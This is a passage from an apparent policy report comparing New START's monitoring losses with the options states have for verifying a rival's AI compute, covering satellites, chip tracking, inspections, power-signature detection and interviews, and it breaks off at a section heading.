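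The findings for 2024 also match a forecast in *Nuclear Arms Control without a Treaty?* by the research organisation CNA (2019). CNA expected that if the treaty lapsed, the United States would still detect large-scale loading of extra warheads but would become less able to judge exact numbers. Satellites might follow convoys to the places where crews load missiles, but much of that work takes place under cover, and the trucks may be carrying decoys as well as warheads.

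None of these interruptions was a clean experiment. Russia suspended the treaty during a war, when its reasons to hide things were also changing, and it kept promising to respect the limits. American analysts still had the last Russian declaration, which had put the warhead total close to 1,550. They therefore probably knew more in 2024 than they would have if there had never been a treaty, so comparing 2022 with 2024 understates what the treaty contributed. New START also dealt with a rival whose missile bases the United States had watched for decades. A treaty on a newer and less familiar activity might add more, or it might add less because its inspectors didn't know where to look.

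### The cost of replacing the treaty's data

Chilton testified in 2010 that without the treaty the United States would have to devote more of its scarcest intelligence equipment and analysts to Russian nuclear forces. CNA tried to work out how much more, but concluded that no unclassified study could make a full estimate, because that depends on what satellites can do and what else they would have been watching. It instead listed the jobs satellites would have to take over.

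CNA used the example of President Putin's 2015 announcement that 40 more long-range missiles would enter service. Under the treaty, Russia gave notice before each new missile left the factory, named the base it was going to and reported when older missiles left service. Without the treaty, the United States would need near-constant surveillance of the factories, the missiles' routes or likely destinations, the bases and the storage sites to learn the same things. CNA also expected a shortage of American specialists on Russia, whose number had been falling since the 1990s. Those who remained were used to working with treaty data.

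Figures exist for a few other costs. Smith cites Defense Department testimony from 1991 that permanent monitoring at Votkinsk and at a site in Utah cost the United States $12.4 million a year, far less than the price of a reconnaissance satellite. The two aren't substitutes, since monitors at a factory gate can't search for a hidden factory. The Congressional Budget Office (2020) examined what the Pentagon might spend if it enlarged its nuclear forces after the treaty expired. That spending would be a response to uncertainty, which the office expected to grow over time, rather than a way to reduce it.

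New START expired in February 2026. Since then, officials and analysts have described the loss without quantifying it. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* that inspections had helped the intelligence agencies understand how Russia's forces were organised, and had helped Russia understand US forces in the same way. The Washington Times (2026) reported warnings from others of a massive intelligence gap, and also quoted critics who welcomed the treaty's end. By then the treaty had produced no Russian data for three years, and the Atlantic Council (2026) called it a hollow shell. Most of the information had been lost in 2023, so the expiry mainly removed the limits and the legal promise not to interfere with satellites.

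The treaty's expiration also made American intelligence harder to judge from outside. When the Senate approved New START, it required the government to certify each year that its satellites and other technical means were good enough to monitor Russia's compliance. That requirement and the annual compliance report lapsed with the treaty, as NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress’s Oversight Tools Shouldn’t* points out. NTI, a nuclear risk-reduction group, wants Congress to create new reporting rules. Until it does, legislators will hear less about how well the agencies can monitor Russia, even though the country now depends on them more.

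Independent researchers still publish estimates. In May 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) put Russia's deployed strategic warheads at about 1,796, with roughly 892 on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, so this total can't be compared directly with the treaty's limit of 1,550. The missile warheads alone come to 1,596, slightly above the limit. But if that estimate is 3 per cent too high, the true number is below the limit, and the inspections and declarations that might have settled the question have ended.

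Russia had offered in September 2025 to keep to the numerical limits for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but apparently never formally answered before the treaty expired. The offer was almost the reverse of Bond's protocol, keeping the limits but leaving out the information. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

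## What intelligence would show about a rival's AI programme with no agreement

American analysts had watched Russian missile bases for decades before they lost New START's data. No agency has a comparable record of observing AI data centres, because most of the large ones are only a few years old. Anyone estimating what intelligence would show about AI without an agreement therefore has to assess each source of intelligence separately.

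*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of checking an agreement by whose cooperation each requires. A state can use five by itself: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections, which need the suspected country's consent. The other two use chips that report their location or use, which need rules for the companies that make them. Without an agreement, a state would have the first five plus its ordinary spying.

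Some ways of monitoring a rival depend more on its consent than others. A satellite can photograph a power station without permission, but an agency that wants the electricity company's meter readings has to ask for them or steal them.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses | Does it need the rival's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling and power equipment, rough capacity | Small or disguised sites, and the work inside | No |
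| Heat and power use | Whether a site is running, and roughly how hard | Whether a steady load comes from AI or other industry | Not for heat images; yes for meter readings, unless spies get them |
| Chip sales and customs records | How much computing a country or company could have | Where the chips are; smuggled chips | Not for the seller's records |
| Finance | Large purchases, chip rentals, hiring | Front companies and payments within a government | Mostly not |
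| Intercepted communications | Plans, results, sometimes the models themselves | Isolated networks | No |
| Human sources | A site's purpose, and projects nobody suspected | Small, tightly guarded teams | No |
| Published research | Methods, and who works on what | Anything withheld | No, but the rival can stop publishing |
| Released models | What the models can do | Unreleased models | No, but the rival can stop releasing them |
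| Staff movement | A new project drawing people in | Research done by AI systems | No |

### Finding the buildings

Large data centres are the easiest part of an AI programme to see. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguishes one from a warehouse or factory. Analysts count and measure the fans to work out how much heat the cooling units can remove, then use that to estimate the site's power and number of chips. Where Epoch AI had another power figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. It had adjusted the model to fit those cases, so errors at new sites may be larger.

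The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, based on satellite images, company disclosures and data on Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* lists one building there as operational, partly because the moving fans on its cooling towers left coloured smears in the image.

Huawei's chips use more electricity than Nvidia's H100s for the same work, which makes a site that runs on them easier to detect. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts 100,000 actual H100s at roughly 130 megawatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts each.

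Satellite images can also be used to check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with statements by its builder, Khazna. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been still only nearing completion in August.

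In these cases the analysts already knew roughly where to look. Epoch AI finds its sites mainly through announcements, news reports, databases and social media. The Federation considers ordinary satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centres without such leads, or to following what happens in them after construction.

Outsiders can now locate nearly half of the world's AI computing. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 per cent across 86 sites. On 3 December the estimate was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence range from 30 to 79. Koopmanschap and Barten put the share at only 15 per cent of 20.2 million AI chips in July 2026, but that percentage dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered.

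Much of the remainder is probably not hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, mostly those that opened in 2024 or later, so it leaves out many ordinary smaller ones.

### The smallest site a satellite can find

Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts can find most undisguised sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts. They take that size from the satellite-image classifier discussed earlier, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed four smaller ones of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, including a small university cluster. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier's real limit could lie anywhere in that range.

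One open study of this kind can show that detection at 10 megawatts is possible. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it can't show that smaller sites would escape an intelligence agency with better images and more analysts. A perfect score in a small sample doesn't rule out misses, because software that overlooks one large site in ten would still find all 20 sites in a sample of 20 about 12 per cent of the time.

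Recognising known data centres is also easier than searching a whole country for unknown ones. If the software wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads.

The limit has a physical explanation, which makes it more believable than the sample alone would. A 10-megawatt site fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building that small. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. Smaller data centres can use the same cooling equipment as neighbouring buildings.

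| Site, in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible from above | Time to complete 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Large arrays of towers or chillers | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Towers or chillers, unusual for the building's size | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | Nearly 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 8 years |

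The last column again assumes that the chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed. It shows how much the value of satellites depends on what A is trying to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed size, ranging from 10^24 operations in the strictest to 10^27 in the two loosest.

A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. If nobody disguised large sites or split the work among small ones, satellites alone might be almost enough to police that limit. They would be little help with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents could exceed in a month.

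Some large sites are hard to recognise even when nobody is hiding them. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, and Epoch AI notes that a single centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

Heat images might help with such buildings. Wasil and colleagues called infrared imaging particularly promising in 2024, because the heat from computing is difficult to mask. The Federation still lists it as a subject for future research on data centres. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can record heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

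Electricity records would be of limited help in finding a rival's data centres. Data centres draw steady power day and night, which distinguishes them from most shops and offices but not from smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. An agency that saw a steady load of 10 megawatts on a rival's grid would still have to work out what was using it.

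Deliberate concealment makes all these methods less reliable, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that even underwater data centres could technically support training at the top of that range, though this would be very demanding, largely because AI hardware needs so much hands-on maintenance. It recommends that intelligence agencies research how to detect such sites.

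### Following chips and money

Sales records let analysts estimate how much computing a rival has without locating the hardware. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

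The bound is looser than it sounds, because knowing who bought a chip doesn't establish where it is. A government could have a well-known company buy chips openly and then move some to a secret site, and Epoch AI's list would still have the right owner for every chip. Chip tracking under an agreement is meant to show where the chips are.

The totals are also estimates, which Epoch AI bases on financial reports and analysts' figures, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Outsiders can estimate China's chip output from its supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. On that basis, Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China supplied in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Such an estimate can put an upper limit on the size of a secret Chinese programme,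 wherever it was located.

China publishes its own totals of computing capacity. Officials at a conference there put the total at 788 exaflops by June 2025, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). An exaflop is 10^18 operations per second, so this is roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is nearly as large, at 660,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts could therefore be badly wrong about China's total if they misjudged how many of the smuggled chips the official figure includes.

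Customs records show legal chip imports, and Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for shipments far above what a region's known data centres need. This check misses smuggled and domestically made chips. Financial intelligence can pick up large purchases, chip rentals and hiring, though front companies obscure them. There are also many organisations to watch. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by Strider, a company that sells intelligence services, and SCSP, an American think tank, counts 856 organisations involved in China's data-centre construction.

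Some of a rival's AI work takes place in other countries, where it is easier to watch. Weijers, Veld and Baker examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 per cent of them by investment value. The US government has legal power over these companies, and Chinese AI developers depend partly on foreign cloud computing, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

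American and Chinese companies also rent space in the same buildings abroad. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that this gives Chinese spies physical access to American equipment. Presumably American spies could get access to Chinese equipment in the same way. But a government that really wanted to hide a project would probably keep it at home.

### Seeing what happens inside

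If every chip at Horinger worked on one training run, the site could complete 10^26 operations in about five weeks. The chips could instead be answering customers' questions, and analysts can't tell which from a photograph. Even in the United States, Epoch AI often cannot tell which company is using a data centre, because rental agreements are frequently secret. Analysts can use a site's size to set an upper limit on what a rival could have trained there.

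Research on algorithms leaves even less to photograph. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two large models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". Satellites are good at detecting clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which are more than a thousand times larger.

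A rival might still be unable to hide all its research. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team trying to advance the frontier has to test them on more chips. That would make the team easier to find, although how much computing such research needs is in dispute.

Intercepted communications and stolen files can reveal things that satellites cannot. Scher and Thiergart suggest spying in these ways on AI developers, data centres and chip makers. A successful break-in might produce training records, internal test results or the model itself.

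Leaks can also provide some information about a rival's AI programme, but intelligence agencies can't count on getting them. In 2026 a transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, became public. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* describes the transcript as important because Liang was so specific about the company's computing and how it trains its models.

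Human sources can reveal a project that nobody had thought to look for. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewarding and protecting whistleblowers, citing an American scheme that pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. The larger a secret project is, the more people could report it. But its managers can keep the team small and cut it off from outsiders. A whistleblower in an authoritarian country also takes a far greater risk than someone reporting financial fraud in the United States.

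Staff movements may also reveal a project. Scher thinks it reasonable to estimate that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI, which is few enough for agencies to track many of them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest watching for researchers whose behaviour changes in ways that point to secret work. Such changes can have innocent causes. For example, a researcher may stop publishing because their company has decided to keep its methods from competitors.

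Published papers are easier to track. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an early system for monitoring Chinese AI work. Papers reveal methods and collaborations, but only for work that researchers and their government are willing to make public.

Released models are better evidence of capability, because another government can test them directly. But the test comes late, because a developer may have used the model internally for months before releasing it. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a possible future where a powerful Chinese model stays inside laboratories and ministries and outsiders hear only rumours. Another government would struggle to judge such a model's capability, let alone decide whether to threaten sabotage over it.

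Automated research could weaken several of these sources at once. If AI systems do most of the work, a secret project needs fewer scientists, so there are fewer people to recruit, follow or overhear, and fewer who might change jobs or complain to journalists. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A forecast of what intelligence would show without an agreement should therefore give less weight to human sources and staff movement in later years.

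### Open and closed countries

The United States is easier to watch than China in most respects. Epoch AI's database still consists mostly of American sites, partly because local governments there often post building and air-pollution permits online. Residents can investigate too. In Memphis, xAI, the company behind the Grok models, had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre, but by April 2025, according to the Federation, photographs from a commissioned flight had shown 35. A foreign government can't count on being allowed to fly over a Chinese site.

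American companies try to keep their data centre plans quiet. Kainz (2025), in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, describes a farmer, Grosser, whose land an unnamed company wanted to buy. The company's representative offered Grosser limited details of the project in return for signing a non-disclosure agreement. Grosser refused and talked to a reporter. These agreements keep some facts from the public, but a company can't easily stop Americans who refuse to sign from talking.

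Chinese agencies can also steal information that isn't public. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which the attackers took intellectual property. The underlying report's sources for the attack were national security officials and data-centre operators.

Some information about China's AI data centres is public. Strider and SCSP cite a Chinese government-affiliated institute that counted more than 250 built or announced by mid-2024. Their report gave addresses, operating status and computing capacity for 207, according to The Washington Times (2025). If a private company could compile that list, American agencies could probably do at least as well. But Beijing could tell local governments and companies to publish less, and such a list would soon go out of date.

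Chinese developers have released many of their best models as files that anyone can download and examine, while the leading American companies mostly sell access and keep the files. Washington may therefore learn more from Chinese models than Beijing does from American ones, though Beijing may know more about where its rival's computing is. Washington would probably learn more than Beijing from an agreement that opened data centres on both sides equally.

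### How well the agencies track each other

The public has little direct evidence of what American and Chinese intelligence agencies know about AI development in the other country. The best-known surprise came in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. DeepSeek had published a paper on the model underlying R1 a month earlier. The episode shows that investors had overlooked public information, but it doesn't show whether the intelligence agencies had overlooked it too.

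Intelligence agencies tell case officers, who recruit and run spies, what information to collect. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), written by a former insider and published in the CIA's journal, argues that this system is "insufficient" for a field that changes as fast as AI. An officer who came across something important without having been asked for it might not recognise its value, so Mulligan wants all case officers to have basic training in AI.

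He left the CIA in 2014, and the article is mainly about what officers should do rather than how they perform now. Still, the problem he describes affects the sources A would most need to learn about unreleased models and secret research. He also expects AI to help security services follow foreign officers and to help informants invent convincing reports. But he thinks some people who work on AI are uneasy about its dangers and might talk for that reason.

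Official statements give a general picture of China's AI programme. The House Select Committee describes China as having some of the world's best AI engineers, but weaker chips and models that lag behind. This helps with export policy, but it doesn't show whether American agencies could find one secret site or recognise an unusual training run. Public estimates of total computing also vary, and Tao cites two that don't measure quite the same thing. Epoch AI's figures put the American lead at about fivefold, while RAND estimates that the advantage in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold.

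The agencies' real abilities are secret, but published work gives a reasonable minimum for how well they can detect undisguised sites, since an agency can buy the same commercial images as Epoch AI and add its own. No published result sets a minimum for hidden sites, because nobody has publicly tested an agency against a government that was trying to hide a site. Officials with access to classified results can use their own figures. Everyone else has to try a wide range of values for d, the chance of detection, and see whether the case for an agreement holds for all of them.

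## What declarations, inspections and data-sharing would add

An intelligence agency working alone can find most large data centres that nobody has disguised, but it learns little about what the computers inside are doing. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that a state's own methods are of limited use for finding this out, and that methods that need the rival's cooperation have great potential.

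How much an agreement adds depends on where B cheats. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Mauricio Baker wrote with four colleagues in 2025, splits the inspectors' job into four questions:

1. Did B describe its declared AI work truthfully?
2. Does that work follow the rules?
3. Are the declared computers doing anything else?
4. Does B have large numbers of AI chips that it has not declared?

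The first three questions concern buildings that B admits to owning, so inspectors can ask to go inside. Answering the fourth requires finding the building first.

### Declarations

Baker and colleagues would make any organisation with thousands of high-end AI chips declare, in confidence, which clusters it owns and what it uses them for. Ownership is less sensitive than use. A list of data centres might help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. A full declaration of use would include models, data and training code, which companies guard closely. Baker and colleagues would therefore have secured computers check this material, so that foreign officials would not need to read it.

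A list of sites is useful to A's analysts even if they can't inspect any of them. As in the earlier example, a newly spotted data centre is much stronger evidence of cheating if B was supposed to list it. The list also shortens the search. If analysts find 300 possible data centres in satellite images and B has declared 240 of them, they have 60 left to investigate.

Some of the declared numbers can also be checked from outside. For example, Epoch AI's estimates of a site's power are accurate enough to show that a site declared only half its chips, but not that it left out a tenth.

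According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), American, Chinese and European rules already require some self-reporting by AI developers, but this does not replace outside oversight. Under an agreement, the reports would also make governments answerable for their companies. Baker and colleagues expect a government to notice a violation on its own territory sooner than foreign inspectors would. If B had a duty to report violations, staying silent about a company's secret cluster would make it look complicit, and it could less easily say that it knew nothing.

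The rules also have to stop B from combining small violations. If the limit for each kind of violation is 10,000 chips, B might hide 6,000 and misuse another 6,000 at a declared site without exceeding either limit. Baker and colleagues suggest setting each limit at half the total that matters.

### A promise not to hide sites

An AI agreement could copy New START's ban on interfering with satellites or hiding things from them, for instance by prohibiting jamming and roofs built to conceal cooling equipment. This would protect what A can already see rather than add to it.

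The promise helps most if B would otherwise have hidden its sites for ordinary security reasons and is willing to stop. If B is determined to cheat, it will presumably break this promise too, but then a disguised building would itself be evidence of a breach. The promise would need careful wording, because some owners enclose cooling equipment only to reduce noise.

### Inside a declared site

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an inspection could work under American export controls, and suggests that the same methods could serve an international agreement. Before the visit, the owner hands over an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the shipping records. The inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. As with New START's missiles, a random sample is much more likely to catch a large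 fraud than a small one.

Inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they know which chips should be there. American export records would not be enough, because they show what a buyer has received, not what a building holds today. An agreement would have to require current inventories.

Even careful inspectors can be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers stood in for machines already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check credentials in advance, look for tampered labels and confirm that the machines work. A government could stage a better deception than a few smugglers,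 so inspectors in China or the United States would need the right to do at least this much.

Visits are expensive, and Avellar and Grunewald would save them for risky cases. Video tours cost less, but the host could stage the scene or fake the pictures with AI. Another method measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within a four-millisecond round trip is at most 400 kilometres away. The owner can delay an answer to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer unless someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from another machine. The method is also of little use for chips in transit or in a warehouse.

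Nuclear inspectors visit some facilities during construction to make sure nobody adds hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centres, and installing cameras to show whether anyone later removes chips.

### What the chips are doing

An inspector can count every chip in a building without learning whether they are training a forbidden model. One answer is for the owner to log how the chips' time is used and for inspectors to confirm as much of the log as they can. Both sides can then see whether the unconfirmed time would be enough for a violation.

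Suppose a site has 100,000 H100-equivalents, which provide 72 million chip-hours over 30 days. At 40 per cent of top speed, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm 95 per cent of the site's log of chip use, the unconfirmed 3.6 million chip-hours are too few for that run. If they can confirm only 90 per cent, the unconfirmed 7.2 million are just enough. Even at 95 per cent, a cheater could spread the run over two months, when the unconfirmed chip-hours would add up to 7.2 million.

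Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating random parts of it on computers that both sides trust and seeing whether the results match. They could also tap the cables between chips and compare a sample of the traffic with what the declared work should produce. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) takes this second approach. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips.

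Chips could keep the log themselves, which would give inspectors the most detailed view. But inspectors would have to trust chips that B's own companies may have designed, and the security record of such chips is poor. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of the relevant protections. They calculate that replacing 4 million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

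In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose a simpler restriction, a limit on how much data can pass between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions in text, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to the code. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if no method gives enough confidence, B can switch chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

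### Listening to the power supply

Training a large model makes a data centre's power use rise and fall about once a second. Thousands of chips draw a lot of power while they calculate together, then less while they exchange results. Chips that answer users' questions don't share a cycle like this. Kimpson and colleagues wrote software that tracks the cycle even when it speeds up or slows down, and in October 2026 they published tests of it on simulated readings from a whole data centre.

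When the operator hid nothing, the software detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of electricity meter readings. It wrongly flagged 1 per cent of cases in which the site was mainly serving users. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, because at one a second detection fell to 33 per cent. An electricity company's billing meter typically records use every 15 or 30 minutes, and no satellite measures electricity use. A would therefore need its own tamper-evident meter at B's site, which it is unlikely to get without an agreement.

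Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways to disguise training. Only one hid it in more than about a quarter of five-minute observations, and the strongest form of that disguise hid it in 73 per cent. But training runs last for weeks, so they also followed disguised runs for a simulated day.

A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent in each would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. The periods were therefore combined into a single test, designed to raise a false alarm in only 0.1 per cent of innocent runs.

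| Time observed | Strongest disguise: runs detected | Weaker form of the same disguise: runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44% | 68% |
| 6 hours | 75% | 100% |
| 24 hours | 87% | 100% |

An hour of metering catches far fewer than the 98 per cent of runs expected if each five-minute period gave an independent 27 per cent chance of detection. This is partly because the combined test requires stronger evidence and partly because the same runs keep going undetected. About one run in eight would probably never have triggered the alarm, however long the meter ran.

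In a small experiment, an operator using the strongest disguise needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result, which would nearly double the chip-hours missing from the site's log. The experiment used a tiny model, so the extra computing needed for a frontier model could be quite different.

An alarm shows only that a site's power use has a training-like rhythm. Some routine batch work has one too, and so would any small training runs the agreement permits. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per test, inspectors who restarted the test every day at 100 honest sites would get about 36 false alarms a year. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method at a real data centre with many chips, or modelled a site that completely smooths its power use before it reaches the meter. Power metering looks promising enough to justify a trial, but negotiators can't yet rely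 on these percentages.

### Comparing chips made with chips declared

Production records give A a total to compare with B's declarations. Collecting them is practical because so few companies can make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

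Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement to stop the premature development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory through sale to installation, and production would have to stop wherever they could not track them. The United States could get many of the same records from friendly companies without an agreement, so it would gain most from records of chips made in China. China would gain most from records of those made elsewhere.

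Here is how the comparison might work, with invented numbers in H100-equivalents:

- B has made or imported 2,000,000, give or take 60,000.
- It has declared 1,850,000, which inspectors have counted to within 10,000.
- Another 100,000 have failed, give or take 30,000.

That leaves 2,000,000 − 1,850,000 − 100,000 = 50,000 unexplained. If the three errors are independent, the error in the remainder is the square root of the sum of their squares:

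√(60,000² + 10,000² + 30,000²) ≈ 68,000

The missing 50,000 could therefore be a secret cluster or a bookkeeping error. All A can say is that B probably isn't hiding more than 118,000. Better records would narrow the range:

| Records available to A | Error in the remainder | Likely number missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside estimates of production | ±68,000 | 0 to 118,000 |
| Factory records, accurate to 10,000 | ±33,000 | 17,000 to 83,000 |
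| The same, and inspectors collect failed chips, cutting that error to 5,000 | ±15,000 | 35,000 to 65,000 |

With the last two sets of records, A has good evidence that chips are missing, though it still doesn't know where they are. But if the remainder had been zero, even the best records could not have ruled out about 15,000 hidden H100-equivalents. That is less than one per cent of B's stock, but enough for a run of 10^25 operations in under a month. If B had twice as many chips, the same percentage errors could hide twice as many.

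The square-root rule also assumes that mistakes are honest. B could report working chips as failed, and these lies would all push the total in the same direction. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors trace random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, which would make this lie riskier.

The first comparison would be much rougher for China than in the example. Epoch AI's range for the number of H100-equivalents smuggled into the country by the end of 2025 is 1.3 million wide. Inspectors could keep good records of new chips from the first day, but for older ones they would depend partly on what China chose to declare.

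### Talking to the staff

Without an agreement, spies can approach a rival's engineers but can't insist on meeting them. Baker and colleagues propose giving inspectors regular, private contact with staff, who could see parts of their employer's declarations and report anything false. In ordinary interviews, people who had agreed to lie might also contradict one another.

The more people work on a secret project, the more likely it is that one of them will talk. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. If each person had an independent 1 per cent chance of talking in a given year, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one of 287 people talked that year, and a 26 per cent chance for a group of 30. The true chances would probably be lower, because a government would pick loyal people and watch them.

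Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could train AI systems to refuse work that breaks an agreement. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

### What could start now

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checking: logs kept by chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They argue that each could eventually help answer all four questions. But A has national intelligence with or without an agreement, so the agreement adds at most five layers. Three of those depend on technology that needs substantial development.

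| Method | When it could start | At declared sites | Against hidden sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Now | Give inspectors figures to check | Make an unlisted site a breach |
| Inspections and chip counts | Now | Show which chips are there | Help only once someone suspects a site |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Now | Can reveal false declarations | Can reveal a site if enough people know |
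| Location by response time | About a year | Shows whether chips have moved | Shows that chips are missing, but not where they are |
| Tracking new chips | In stages | Confirms totals | Limits the supply |
| Power meters | After trials at real sites | Could detect training | No help |
| Network taps and chip logs | After years of research | Could show what the chips ran | Little help |

Some new chip designs could be more useful against hidden sites. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would slow down or stop unless they regularly received a licence, which would make a stolen or undeclared chip nearly useless. But manufacturers would have to make this mechanism very hard to remove, and it wouldn't affect chips already in use.

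The main designs seem to differ on how soon a full system is possible. Scher and Thiergart think many AI agreements could probably be verified even at short notice, although most of the methods they list need years of research. Harack and colleagues say rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

Much of the difference comes from how much access each group expects governments to give. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and would use more intrusive inspections in place of missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that the checks must also cover military and intelligence work without exposing its secrets, and that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss. Their solution needs special checking devices in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified.

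*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) brought Chinese and Western researchers together to work on verification. It groups the options into human oversight, technical proof and changes to infrastructure, but concludes that finding practical arrangements will take more research and testing. Work on the hardest parts started with little funding. For one leading type of checking device, Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in research grants in 2024, less than the price of 150 H100 chips at $30,000 each.

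An agreement signed soon would therefore add lists, visits, chip counts and interviews. A would then know much more about where B's declared chips are, but would have only partial knowledge of what they are being used for.

### The chips that would escape

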